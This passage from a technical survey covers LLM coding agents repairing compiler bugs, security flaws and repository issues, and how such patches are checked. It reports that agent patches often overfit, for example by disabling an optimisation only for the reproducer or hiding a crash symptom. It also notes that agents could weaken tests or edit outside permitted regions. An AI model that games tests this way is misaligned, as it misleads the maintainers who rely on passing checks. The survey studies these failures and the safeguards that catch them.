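A third group of patches changed the right part of the code, but incorrectly. Some disabled an optimisation in the problematic cases, some worked only for the reproducer, and some blocked later optimisations. A patch by Qwen 3 Max, a model from Alibaba, has the first two faults. It adds 25 lines to a component that replaces comparisons whose result is already known. These lines turn the replacement off for certain comparisons with 0, and a comment above them calls them a fix for the test case. The same bug could still appear in a comparison with 1, and correct programs that match the pattern lose an optimisation.

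Alive2 can't detect a disabled optimisation. A compiler that returns every program unchanged satisfies refinement, because every function refines itself. Only the regression tests guard against slower compiled code, and they cover only the optimisations for which someone has written a test.

Limiting the size of an edit would not prevent bad fixes either. DeepSeek's four-line patch is much shorter than the average developer fix, and it would probably also count as minimal, since removing it brings back the crash.

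A good patch can be longer. GPT 5 fixed one miscompilation with about 25 additional lines, and the maintainer noted that its patch produced better optimised code for the reproducer than the developers' own fix did. LLVM can mark a comparison as being between two numbers of the same sign, and if the signs differ, the result is unusable. The bug arose when LLVM merged two comparisons and one of them ran in cases where the original program would have skipped it. GPT 5's patch removes the mark in those cases.

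Patches for miscompilations held up much better under review than patches for crashes:

| Agent and model | Bug type | Passed the tests | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| llvm-autofix-mini with GPT 5 | Crash (160) | 91 | 29 (32% of passed) |
| llvm-autofix-mini with GPT 5 | Miscompilation (69) | 27 | 17 (63% of passed) |
| mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek V3.2 | Crash (160) | 67 | 19 (28% of passed) |
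| mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek V3.2 | Miscompilation (69) | 22 | 14 (64% of passed) |

Miscompilations were harder to fix on average across the models, as Zheng and colleagues conclude, but the two strongest combinations produced valid fixes for a larger share of the miscompilations than of the crashes. One likely reason is that a patch can stop a crash in many bad ways, whereas a miscompilation patch must lead to output that Alive2 accepts for all inputs. The two kinds of bug also differ in other ways, so this is only indirect evidence that a formal checker makes passing patches more trustworthy.

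### Checking one output or the whole compiler

Even for miscompilations, more than a third of the passing patches were invalid. Alive2 checks what the patched compiler did to a particular program, but the patch has to be correct for every program.

Let $C_p$ be the compiler after patch $p$, and let $r$ be the reproducer. If Alive2 accepts the new output, it has established (within its limits on loops) that:

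$$\forall x:\; C_p(r)(x)\subseteq r(x)$$

A correct patch needs a much stronger property, where $q$ stands for any program:

$$\forall q\;\forall x:\; C_p(q)(x)\subseteq q(x)$$

A counterexample to the patch consists of a program that the patched compiler mistranslates and an input that reveals the error. Alive2 can find the input once it has the program, but it doesn't search for programs, and the regression tests supply only a fixed list of them.

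In the half-precision example, suppose a patch keeps the absolute value only when the numbers have 16 bits. Alive2 could then prove the new output correct for all 65,536 possible inputs. But the patch would still be overfitted, to one program instead of a few inputs, because the same function written for 32-bit numbers could return the wrong sign.

In *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model*, Lee, Kim and colleagues draw the same distinction for optimisations that involve memory. They chose to check individual programs because automatically verifying the optimisations' source code was not feasible.

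### Generating more programs to check

A harness can narrow the gap by generating more programs for Alive2 to check. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, did this for 19 missing peephole optimisations, which replace a few neighbouring instructions with more efficient ones. For each task, they generated up to 1,000 variants of the developers' tests by changing details such as constants, operators or number sizes. The patched compiler optimised each variant, then Alive2 checked the result and another tool estimated its speed.

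One task concerns code that shifts the number 4 right by `x` places and keeps only the lowest bit. In binary, 4 is 100, so that bit is 1 only when `x` is 2, and the compiler can replace the code with the comparison `x == 2`. The developer's patch handles all powers of two, as well as constants such as 15 (1111 in binary), where the bit is 1 whenever `x` is below 4. A patch from OpenAI's Codex agent handles powers of two but not constants like 15, and it handles only one of the two kinds of right shift.

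Such overly narrow patches were the most common problem, affecting between 9 and 13 of the 19 tasks for each model. Outright wrong transformations were rarer. Across three attempts per task, GPT 5.4 produced at least one wrong transformation on 5 tasks, Gemini 3 Flash on 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on none. The developers' patches produced none either. Each model matched the developers' patches on speed as well, across all the variants, in at most 28% of its attempts.

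Relying on LLVM's own tests would have distorted the results, because they compare the output with an expected text. In one task, the program adds up eight copies of a one-bit value. The sum is always even, so its lowest bit is 0, and some agents' patches reduced the whole calculation to that constant. These patches failed the test because the expected text was a longer sequence that counts bits. Xu and colleagues then submitted a change to LLVM that allows the better result, and the project accepted it.

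Some failures come from interactions with code that the patch doesn't touch. A new rule may rewrite A as B while an existing rule rewrites B as A. Both rules can be correct, but together they can keep the compiler running forever. Every model in the study produced at least one patch with conflicting rewrites.

The agents also added more code than the developers did, a net 27 to 44 lines on average compared with 18. Xu and colleagues suspect that agents tend to add a new rule rather than rework an existing one.

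The study used the generated programs only to grade finished patches. Xu and colleagues suggest also giving them to the agent while it works. This would complete the counterexample-guided loop for compilers, because a generator would supply the failing program and Alive2 would supply the failing input. The loop still wouldn't prove that a patch is correct for all programs.

### Proving a rewrite in general

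Proving an optimisation correct once would avoid having to check it on each program. Alive, the predecessor of Alive2, lets developers write an optimisation as a rule in a small language, without specifying details such as the number of bits. According to Kang, Kim and colleagues (2018), this approach remained limited to peephole optimisations because more complex ones are hard to translate faithfully into Alive's language, which also can't express loops.

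*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends general proofs further with a tool called Trivet. It uses Lean, a proof assistant with a small core that checks every step. Trivet takes the code before and after a transformation and generates a partial proof that handles the routine cases of undefined behaviour. A language model fills the remaining holes and receives Lean's error messages when a proof fails. In parallel, the model proposes counterexamples, which Lean also checks. Trivet rejects any proof that changes the theorem or the two programs.

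Trivet uses the sketch-and-hole method with a sound checker. It proved all 74 correct transformations in a test set and refuted 73 of the 74 incorrect ones. Many of the proofs hold for numbers of any size, and some cover loops with any number of iterations, whereas Alive2 needs fixed sizes and a limit on iterations. The model completed 26 more proofs with the partial proofs than without them.

But Trivet proves that a transformation is correct without checking the C++ code that decides when to apply it. In the half-precision example, the rule for removing an absolute value from a non-negative number is correct and could have been proved. The bug was in the analysis that wrongly reported `s` as non-negative, so a patch would still need to be tested on many programs and reviewed by someone who understands that analysis.

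## Patching security vulnerabilities from a crashing input

Alive2 can check a fix for a miscompilation because it has the original program to compare with. A security bug often comes with only a single input that crashes the program. After the patch, that input must no longer cause an error, but nothing specifies what the program should do instead.

### How a sanitizer turns a hidden error into a failing run

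A C program that writes past the end of a block of memory often keeps running. Team Atlanta, a group led from Georgia Tech, explains that the hardware catches only accesses to memory that the program is not allowed to use. A write one byte past the end may corrupt other data or have no visible effect.

A sanitizer makes such errors visible. AddressSanitizer, the usual choice for memory errors in C, has the compiler insert a check before each memory access and places forbidden zones around each block of memory. When the program touches one of these zones, it stops with a report of the error type, the function calls in progress (the stack trace), and the calls that allocated the block.

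The failing input is the counterexample, and the stack trace shows roughly where the fault is. Many of these inputs come from fuzzers, which run the software on huge numbers of altered inputs until something fails. OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service, does this continuously for open-source projects.

### A miscalculated length and three patches

The function `quote` below puts a text in quotation marks and adds a backslash before any quotation mark inside it:

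```
1   size_t quoted_len(const char *s) {
2       return strlen(s) + 2;
3   }
4   void put(struct buffer *b, char c) {
5       b->data[b->used++] = c;
6   }
7   void quote(struct buffer *b, const char *s) {
8       b->used = 0;
9       b->size = quoted_len(s);
10      b->data = malloc(b->size);
11      put(b, '"');
12      for (; *s; s++) {
13          if (*s == '"') put(b, '\\');
14          put(b, *s);
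15      }
16      put(b, '"');
17  }
```

For the text `6"` (six inches), the result should be `"6\""`, which has five characters. But `quoted_len` ignores the backslash and returns 4, so the last call to `put` writes one byte past the end of the buffer. Without a sanitizer, the program would usually still work, because `malloc` tends to reserve a little more memory than requested. AddressSanitizer stops the run at line 5. Its stack trace lists `put` and `quote`. The mistake is in `quoted_len`, which isn't listed because it has already returned.

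Here are three patches that stop the crash:

- **Early return:** insert `if (b->used == b->size) return;` before line 5.
- **Extra byte:** change the 2 on line 2 to 3.
- **Corrected count:** replace line 2 with a loop that counts two characters for each quotation mark and one for any other character, then adds 2.

The early return prevents this overflow for every text, but it drops the closing quotation mark. The result for `6"` becomes `"6\"`, and a program that reads it will treat the last two characters as part of the text and keep looking for the end. The extra byte is the smallest edit and is in the right function. It gives the correct result for `6"` but overflows on `6"x4"`, which needs nine characters and gets eight. Only the corrected count, the longest of the three edits, works for every text.

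| Check | Early return | Extra byte | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the crashing input | pass | pass | pass |
| Regression tests without inner quotation marks | pass | pass | pass |
| Same output as before on inputs that ran cleanly | pass | pass | pass |
| Fuzzing for more crashes | pass | **fail** | pass |
| Expected output for `6"` | **fail** | pass | pass |

Undoing either wrong patch brings the crash back, so a test for minimal edits would accept both.

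### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition for systems that find and patch security flaws without human help. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours on open-source software with planted flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the teams' code and the organisers' data. The scored tasks came from 24 C and Java repositories of 16,000 to 4.9 million lines. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

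The systems differed a lot, but most followed these steps from crash to patch:

1. A fuzzer or a language model finds an input that triggers an error.
2. A model receives the error report and searches the code for the cause. Four teams made this a separate step, and three of those compared several crashing inputs.
3. The model writes a patch.
4. The system builds the project, replays the crashing input and runs the project's tests, which one team skipped. Any failure goes back to the model.
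5. Most systems replay a wider set of crashing inputs before submitting the patch.

The organisers then tested each patch against the crashing inputs from all the teams. They also reviewed the patches by hand after the competition, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the patching system of the winner, Team Atlanta.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. Patches took 45 minutes on average and ranged in length from one line to more than 300.

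About half of the 202 patches that counted towards the score were correct, but accuracy varied widely between teams. Team Atlanta got 84% of its 37 patches right, while two other teams submitted at least 60 each and got under a third right, mostly because of bursts of bad patches on a few tasks. Shellphish, a university team, got all 11 of its patches right. It fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting, though it may also have had easier flaws to patch.

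DARPA's average cost of about $152 per task is for all successful submissions, including crashing inputs and assessments of bug reports as well as patches, according to the results slides in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The slides list total spending of $359,000, of which $82,000 went on language models. That is roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched, including the cost of finding the flaws and of several teams patching the same one.

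The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these and 11 patches, all in Java projects. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 patches. Neither source gives how many patches the maintainers accepted.

Large codebases caused practical problems too. Wireshark, the largest project, needed about 1 TB of disk space for its compiled files, which may have crashed two teams' systems. Building it also took most of the 30 minutes that Team Atlanta allowed for each flaw. One agent could patch a Wireshark flaw in the laboratory but ran out of time on the same flaw in the competition.

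### CodeMender

Google DeepMind's CodeMender is an agent that writes security patches for real projects. In *Introducing CodeMender* (2025), Popa and Flynn report that open-source projects had accepted 72 of its fixes over six months, some in codebases of up to 4.5 million lines. They don't give the cost. They also don't say how many patches were rejected, so the acceptance rate is unknown.

CodeMender uses a debugger, a code browser and program analysis to look for the cause of a flaw. It tests a patch by fuzzing and by comparing the program's behaviour before and after the change. A second language model reviews the differences between the old and new code and sends its objections back to the agent. Google researchers review every patch before submitting it to a project. In one of Popa and Flynn's examples, the crash report showed a write past the end of a block of memory. The cause, however,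 was in how the program kept track of nested XML elements, and the fix changed only a few lines.

Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz in July 2026. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes how OSS-Fuzz passes the crash details and source code to CodeMender, which explores several possible causes in parallel. The pipeline then checks that the patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the functional tests. During the service's test phase, Google engineers review each patch before the maintainers see it. The service covers memory errors in C and C++ projects, and it sends nothing to projects that restrict AI-written code.

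### How many crash-stopping patches are wrong

Several studies have applied a stricter standard to patches that stopped the crash. Zhang and colleagues gave two agents the 63 planted flaws from the AIxCC final, along with crashing inputs, and reviewed the patches by hand. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated this with ten newer combinations of agent and model.

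In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) checked the agents' patches with tests instead of reviewers. They used tests of the intended behaviour that developers had added when fixing the bugs, covering 112 bugs in 84 projects. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) combined automated testing with human review on 178 bugs in C and C++. They fuzzed each patched program for 12 hours, starting from the original crashing input, then had three people judge whether each surviving patch fixed the cause.

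| Study | Agent and model | Stricter standard | Share of crash-stopping patches judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | MultiRetrieval, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Review by hand | 26 of 57 (46%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Review by hand | 20 of 53 (38%) |
| Team Atlanta | Best of ten combinations | Review by hand | about 20% |
| Le and colleagues | OpenCode, Claude Opus 4.7 | Developers' tests | 33 of 101 (33%) |
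| Wang and colleagues | Codex, GPT-5.2 | Fuzzing and review | 55 of 174 (32%) |
| Wang and colleagues | Kumushi, GPT-5.2 | Fuzzing and review | 46 of 175 (26%) |

The studies use different bugs and standards, so the agents can't be ranked from the table. A developer's test may also reject a reasonable patch that makes a different design choice. Still, for every agent in the table, a substantial share of patches passed the ordinary checks but failed the stricter one. For comparison, *SoK* (2025), a survey of vulnerability repair, cites an estimate that about 12% of security patches in general are defective.

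Better models help, but they still stop crashes much more often than they satisfy developers' tests. In the study by Le and colleagues, the agent stopped the crash for 78% of bugs with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 90% with Opus 4.7. The share of bugs whose patches also passed the developers' tests rose from 44% to 61%.

Team Atlanta sorted 145 wrong patches by type, with some in more than one group. The most common problem, in 55 patches, was a change to the program's normal behavior. For example, several agents added a necessary check but also an early return that skipped later work. Thirty-eight patches hid the symptom, for instance by enlarging a buffer when the fault was an off-by-one length, and 28 addressed the right fault with a check that was too weak.

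Le and colleagues describe a similar case in PHP, whose `range` function crashed on certain pairs of arguments because it treated a non-text value as text. One possible patch raises an error whenever either argument isn't text. This stops the crash and passes the old tests, but also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP should accept by converting the text to a number. The developers' fix corrects the earlier condition that made `range` treat the value as text.

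### When the fault is not on the stack trace

According to an earlier study that Wang and colleagues cite, about 60% of fixes change a function on the stack trace. The trace is therefore a good place to start, but an agent should also be able to edit code outside the functions it lists.

Agents do worse when the trace doesn't include the location of the fix. *Prism* (2026), a system that coordinates several teams of agents, fixed 77 of 92 AIxCC flaws overall, but only 13 of the 21 whose fix location was missing from the trace, compared with about 90% of the others. Every team and baseline agent failed to patch the same seven Java flaws in the AIxCC final. Four of these were infinite loops, for which the error report gives little information about the location.

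In *PatchBench* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues examined patches by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and found that 81% changed a function on the trace. For the 92 bugs that developers had fixed outside the functions on the trace, 64% of the agent's patches still changed one of those functions and stopped the crash.

One of these bugs was in mruby, an implementation of the Ruby language. Its compiler should pack the arguments of a call into an array when there are 15 or more. Because of a wrong constant, the compiler sometimes left them unpacked, and the part of mruby that runs the compiled code then treated an ordinary value as an array. The agent added a check there that the value is an array. This stopped the reported crash, but other functions that read arguments had no such check. If the first argument was itself an array, it would pass the new check, and mruby would use its contents as the whole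 argument list and silently compute the wrong result. The developers instead fixed the condition in the compiler.

Wang and colleagues designed Kumushi to look beyond the original trace. It fuzzes around the crashing input to collect other inputs that crash, then records which functions run in each case. It also uses static analysis to find related functions that may not have run. Each function gets a score $s_f$ between 0 and 1 for each kind of evidence $f$ against it, and Kumushi combines the scores as follows:

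$$s=1-\prod_f(1-s_f)$$

A function that scores 0.85 for appearing on the crash trace and 0.95 for its part in allocating and freeing the memory gets a combined score of $1-0.15\times0.05=0.9925$. The model's prompt includes the 20 most suspicious functions, but the model can still edit other code.

Kumushi and Codex stopped crashes about equally often. On the 144 bugs where both produced a patch that survived fuzzing, reviewers who didn't know which tool wrote each patch preferred Kumushi's 68 times and Codex's 39 times. Kumushi's prompt also contained advice on writing good patches, so the list of functions may not explain the whole difference. Kumushi cost $4.02 per bug on average, and Codex cost $0.86. Of the patches that survived fuzzing, 28% of Kumushi's and 22% of Codex's contained unrelated changes, so better localisation did not prevent over-editing.

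Solver-based localisation did badly on these programs, which have up to a million lines. LoopRepair, another tool in the comparison, uses symbolic execution, which translates a program's paths into formulas for a solver. LoopRepair produced usable output for 5 of the 178 bugs.

### What further checks catch and miss

**Regression tests** catch patches that break behaviour the tests already cover. They rarely distinguish good security patches from bad ones, because the code around an undiscovered bug is often poorly tested. In the study by Le and colleagues, about 95% of the patches by Opus 4.7 passed the projects' existing tests, but only 61% passed the tests that developers had added with the fix.

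**Fuzzing around the crashing input** catches incomplete fixes such as the extra byte in `quoted_len`. In the study by Wang and colleagues, it found failures in 12% of the Codex patches that stopped the original crash. It can also supply new counterexamples for repair. *ContraFix* (2026) describes a system that replays the original input and available variants of the crash after each patch, then returns any failure to the model along with the rejected patch. But fuzzing is slow, and it finds only errors that a sanitizer can detect. It would accept the early return in `put`, as well as a Java patch that catches every exception and continues.

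**Comparison with the old program** catches features that a patch breaks on inputs that used to run cleanly, even if no test covers them. It can't determine the right output for an input that used to crash. It can also flag a correct fix as a mistake, because the old program may have given wrong results without crashing. Some mruby calls did this before the patch, and a proper fix has to change their results.

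Shen and colleagues avoid this problem in PatchBench by comparing each patch with a corrected version of the program that they had checked by hand. Their benchmark contains 213 bugs whose fixes all lie outside the stack trace, so it is harder than a typical set. The three best agents stopped the original crash in over 97% of tasks. Their success rate fell to between 75% and 82% when the patches were tested on more crashing inputs, and to about half when the patched program also had to match the corrected version's ordinary behaviour. This comparison isn't possible when an agent patches a new flaw, because no corrected version exists yet.

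**A language model as a reviewer** can help choose between patches that pass all other checks. Team Atlanta had a model pick one patch from several agents' attempts, and the result generally matched or beat the best single agent. Adding more than three candidates didn't reliably help. The reviewer had no specification of the intended behaviour, so it could still choose a wrong patch. It could also be given only wrong patches.

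For some programs, a harness can check behaviour on formerly crashing inputs without knowing the exact output. For example, a function that removes the quotation marks and backslashes added by `quote` should recover the original text. The early return fails this check on `6"`, and a fuzzer could search for such failures as it does for crashes.

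## Repairing whole repositories by locating first and editing second

A repository with hundreds of thousands of lines is too large for a localiser like CFaults, and a bug report often comes without a failing test to encode in a formula. Language models have replaced the solver by reading the report and searching the code for the lines to change.

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from Python projects on GitHub. A system receives an issue and the repository, and its patch counts as resolving the issue if it passes the developers' tests. SWE-bench Lite has 300 of these tasks, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 that human reviewers checked.

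### Two systems from 2024

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, built a fixed sequence of steps in which the model answers questions but never decides what to do next:

1. The model sees the issue and a tree of file names, and lists suspicious files. A text-similarity search suggests others, and Agentless keeps the top three.
2. The model sees only the headers of the classes and functions in those files, and picks the relevant ones.
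3. The model reads the full code of its picks and names the places to edit. Agentless asks four times, which gives four sets of locations.
4. For each set, the model sees the chosen code with ten lines of context on either side and writes ten patches. Each patch quotes a piece of existing code and supplies its replacement.
5. Agentless keeps the patches that break the fewest existing tests and, where possible, pass a new test that the model wrote from the issue. It submits the most common patch among those left.

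The table shows how often the location of the developers' fix survived each narrowing on SWE-bench Lite, with GPT-4o as the model.

| Narrowed to | Average lines left | Issues with the developers' location still included |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 3,424 | 81.7% |
| Functions and classes | 698 | 58.3% |
| One set of edit locations | 165–213 | 48–50% |

After the first step, most of the loss happens when Agentless narrows the search from the file to the function. It resolved 96 of the 300 issues (32%). For 126 issues, at least one of its 40 patches worked, so the selection step discarded a working patch for 30 of them.

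*AutoCodeRover*, by Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), lets the model direct the search by requesting classes, methods or snippets by name, which the tool looks up in the project's syntax tree. One issue in the web framework Django was a request to include the invalid value in an error message from `ModelChoiceField`. The model looked up that class and got a list of its methods, two of which seemed relevant. It read both and chose `to_python`, which raises the error. A second model then wrote the patch, with up to three tries if the patch was malformed or could not be applied.

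AutoCodeRover resolved 19% of SWE-bench Lite in one attempt. Adding suspicious methods from spectrum-based localisation raised this to 22%, but that experiment used the project developers' tests, which would not exist yet for a new issue. Over three attempts, AutoCodeRover produced plausible patches for 78 issues, and its developers judged 51 of these correct. All but two of the wrong patches changed the same methods as the real fix, so the model had usually found the right place but made the wrong edit.

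| Part of the pattern | Solver-based repair | Agentless | AutoCodeRover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localiser | Finds statements that can account for the failing tests | Model narrows from file names to lines | Model looks up code by name |
| Sketch | Program with holes | Chosen lines with some context | Code at the chosen locations |
| Counterexample | Failing input goes back to the generator | None, failing patches are only filtered out | Failed tests trigger another try, if tests exist |

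### Free-roaming agents have overtaken fixed pipelines

With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 38.8% of SWE-bench Verified, while SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its own commands, resolved 23.2%. Agents with that freedom have since moved ahead. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of them, OpenHands and SWE-agent, each topped the SWE-bench leaderboard during 2025. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that code agents resolve 65–70% of SWE-bench Verified. Models improved a lot in between, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from giving the agent more freedom.

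Ceka and colleagues compared the two designs, Agentless and SWE-agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for both. On issues that would take a person one to four hours, the developers' own fixes changed an average of 6.4 separate blocks of code in 2.1 files. Agentless changed 1.8 blocks in 1.1 files, and a manual review showed that it sometimes fixed one location correctly but missed the others. SWE-agent changed 5.0 blocks in 3.4 files, so it could handle wider fixes, though its patches were often longer than necessary.

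### How often agents find the right place

Locating faults in short programs is now nearly solved. Ramler (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, inserted 610 single-line faults into solutions to programming exercises, and current agents located nearly all of them from the source code alone.

Agents usually find the right file in a repository if the fix is simple. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) reports that agents identified every relevant file in 93.5% of 230 Django tasks, opening only 6.5 files per task on average. Fixes that change several separate blocks are harder. On 404 such bugs in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), Codex edited every file in the developers' fix 75% of the time, Claude Code 66% and Qwen Code 40%. Issues that rely on screenshots are harder still. In *MM-IssueLoc* (2026), even the best system had no correct file among its top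 five guesses for more than 60% of issues.

A system can find the right file and still choose the wrong function. According to *RepoNav* (2026), 44–58% of wrong function guesses were in the correct file. *RGFL* (2026) found that, among the issues a fixed pipeline failed to resolve, the file was wrong in 13%, the function or class in 53%, and the lines in 84%.

These studies count a location as wrong if the developers fixed the bug somewhere else, which is too strict, because a bug can often be fixed in more than one place.

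### What a correct location is worth

In *SWE-sweep*, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) varied what an agent knows about a bug. Their benchmark has 100 repositories, each with several real bugs at once and up to 1.9 million lines of code. By default, the agent gets no bug reports and has to find and fix as many bugs as it can. The next table gives results for GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna on 684 bugs in 20 of the repositories. The bug locations come from the developers' fixes.

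| Information given to the agent | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Files | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Line ranges | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| Line ranges, separate run for each bug | 39.2% | 31.3% |
| Issue texts | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Issue texts and line ranges | 78.1% | 43.8% |
| Issue texts and line ranges, separate run for each bug | 87.3% | 82.9% |

Lieret and colleagues conclude that finding the bugs is the hard part, but knowing where a bug is helps much less than knowing what is wrong. When Sol was given the exact lines and a separate run for each bug, it still failed on about 61% of them. Adding the issue text reduced this to about 13%. Issue texts often also hint at the location, so they are not purely a specification. Xia and colleagues found that about half the issues in SWE-bench Lite identify the file, though fewer than a tenth give the exact lines.

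Giving each bug its own run also helped a lot, especially for Luna. A harness that does this fixes more bugs and produces edits that a reviewer can check one at a time.

Real localisers make mistakes, so giving the agent the true location is the best case. *From Finding to Fixing: How Useful is Fault Localization for Agentic Program Repair?* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) gave free-roaming agents the output of six recent localisers, testing three models on SWE-bench Verified and on 854 Java bugs. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the agent fixed fewer bugs with the localiser's suggestions than without them, and the changes ranged from a loss of 4.45 percentage points to a gain of 0.40. Accurate locations cut the text that the repair model had to process by up to 39%, but running the localiser often cost more than this saved.

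A fixed pipeline can't search again, so it depends more on its localiser. *IssueExec* (2026) replaced only the localisation step of Agentless and raised its success rate on SWE-bench Lite from 32.0% to 37.7%. Imprecise locations can be worse than none. On the security flaws in *PATCHEVAL* (2025), three models repaired an average of 54.3 flaws when given precise lines, 46.3 with no lines and 42.7 with imprecise ones.

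Many issues remain unresolved even when the model is told exactly where to edit. In *A^2Agent* (2026), a pipeline with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model resolved 45.9% of SWE-bench Verified when given the true locations. Much stronger models would do better, but they would still have to work out what the code should do.

### Choosing the size of the hole

A one-line hole is easy to review but may rule out every correct fix. A hole that spans a whole function or file is more likely to allow one, but also lets the model rewrite code that already works. The median developer fix in *SWE-sweep* changes 7 lines in one file, which gives some idea of the size needed. The average is 16.3 lines because a few fixes are very large.

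Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Defects4C*, used the known fix for each bug in C and C++ projects to choose the hole the model had to fill. If the fix was one line or one continuous block, they masked only that code. If the changes were scattered through a function, they asked the model for the whole function. For a new bug, a harness has to choose the hole without this information because the fix isn't known yet.

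A model can read much more code than it is allowed to edit. Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026), in *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, tested 61 combinations of files, functions and lines on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5-mini. The best results generally came from showing the model several relevant files but marking only the exact lines to edit. Successful repairs were most common with about 6 to 10 files. Marking extra lines around the fault often made results worse.

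A change to a function's parameters shows why one continuous hole is sometimes the wrong shape. Suppose a shop's software contains this code:

```
# prices.py
def shipping(weight):
    return 5 + 2 * weight

# cart.py
total = goods + shipping(parcel.weight)

# invoice.py
charge = shipping(order.weight)

# refund.py
refund = paid - shipping(order.weight)
```

An issue reports that parcels sent abroad should cost 10 more. A test puts a 3 kg parcel for another country in the cart and expects shipping of 21, but the program charges 11. The function doesn't know the destination, so it needs a second parameter:

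```
def shipping(weight, abroad):
    return 5 + 2 * weight + (10 if abroad else 0)
```

Each caller must now pass the destination too, for example with `shipping(order.weight, order.abroad)`.

| Region the model may edit | Does it include this fix? |
|---|---|
| The `return` line | No |
| The function `shipping` | No |
| All of `prices.py` | No |
| The function and its three calls | Yes, with 5 changed lines |
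| All four files | Yes, but the model could rewrite anything in them |

The best region here is four small holes in four files. Enlarging the original hole until it reached the last caller would add a lot of unrelated code.

A smaller patch also passes the test. The model can make the parameter optional by writing `abroad=False` in the function header, and then update only the call in `cart.py`. The customer then pays 21 for shipping, but the invoice still shows 11. If the parameter is required, any call the model didn't update fails with an error as soon as it runs, which gives the harness a counterexample and the location of the missing edit.

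### Asking for a region and enforcing it

Telling the model in the prompt which region to edit is the weakest way to keep its edits there. Sepidband and colleagues listed the confirmed edit locations and told the model to "keep the patch minimal and surgical", but their prompt also allowed edits elsewhere if needed. Granite copied reference solutions for the student programs, which shows that an instruction may have little effect.

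Agentless requires each patch to quote the code it replaces, and the model receives only the chosen locations and the code around them, so it has little opportunity to change anything else. But Agentless searches for the quoted text in the original file, and Xia and colleagues describe no check that the match lies within the chosen locations. A harness could add this check by comparing the match's position with a list of permitted line ranges. Alternatively, it could have the model write only the contents of each hole, as *Defects4C* does for masked code.

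A restricted edit tool can't keep an agent's changes inside the allowed region if the agent also has a command line. The agent used in *SWE-sweep* works entirely through shell commands, and a single command can overwrite any file the agent has permission to change. The harness should also compare the finished repository with the original and reject changes outside the region, including new files. The LLVM harness can reject edits to unrelated parts of the compiler, and the proof-repair system TopoVerus rejects any change outside the annotations. *SWE-sweep* restores the original test suite before judging a patch, so an agent gains nothing by weakening a test.

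As with the student programs, an error in localisation does more harm when the system strictly enforces the suggested locations. Shi, Yang and Chen found that agents given completely misleading suggestions often still reached the relevant code, because they were free to look elsewhere. If Agentless had strictly enforced a single set of edit locations, it would have ruled out the developers' fix for about half of the issues.

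### Widening the region when no filling passes

An enforced region therefore needs a rule for when to change it. Agentless tries four sets of locations but never widens them in response to failure, and AutoCodeRover's three tries keep the same location. The following rule combines ideas that researchers have tested separately, but the combination is untested:

1. Start with the smallest complete statements that cover the suspected lines. Let the model read as much other code as it needs.
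2. After a fixed number of rejected patches, try another location of about the same size.
3. If an error points to code outside the region, such as a call with a missing argument, add only that code.
4. If this doesn't help, widen the region to the whole function, then to other functions in the same file, and only then to other files. Test every new patch against all earlier counterexamples.
5. When a patch passes, undo its parts one at a time and rerun the tests to remove anything superfluous.
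6. If the budget runs out, give a person the failed patches and the inputs that ruled them out.

Agentless provides some evidence for trying other locations before widening the region to edit. With 40 patches per issue, it resolved 88 issues using one set of locations and 96 using four sets separately. Merging the four sets into one larger region resolved only 85, although the merged region contained the location of the developers' fix more often than any single set did. These differences are small. Agentless also used GPT-4o, an old model, and a current one might handle the larger region better.

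In *RepoNav*, about half of the wrong guesses about functions were in the right file, which supports searching the rest of the file before moving to another. The harness should also repeat earlier tests, because in *SWE-sweep*, 42 runs across four models lost at least one fix that the agent had already made.

The rule widens the region only when a patch fails the tests. In the shipping example, the patch with the optional parameter passes the only test, so the harness would stop before it reached the invoice. When a patch changes a function's parameters, the harness can list every call to the function and require the agent to update each one or explain why it can stay the same. This check doesn't depend on the tests, but a text search can miss calls that a Python program makes indirectly.

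## How much unneeded code models write, and what reduces it

A model restricted to editing a small region of a program can still write more code there than the bug requires. This over-editing is hard to measure on real bugs because nobody knows how small the fix could have been. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a small bug to a correct function, because reversing that change is a known small fix.

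### Functions with a known smallest fix

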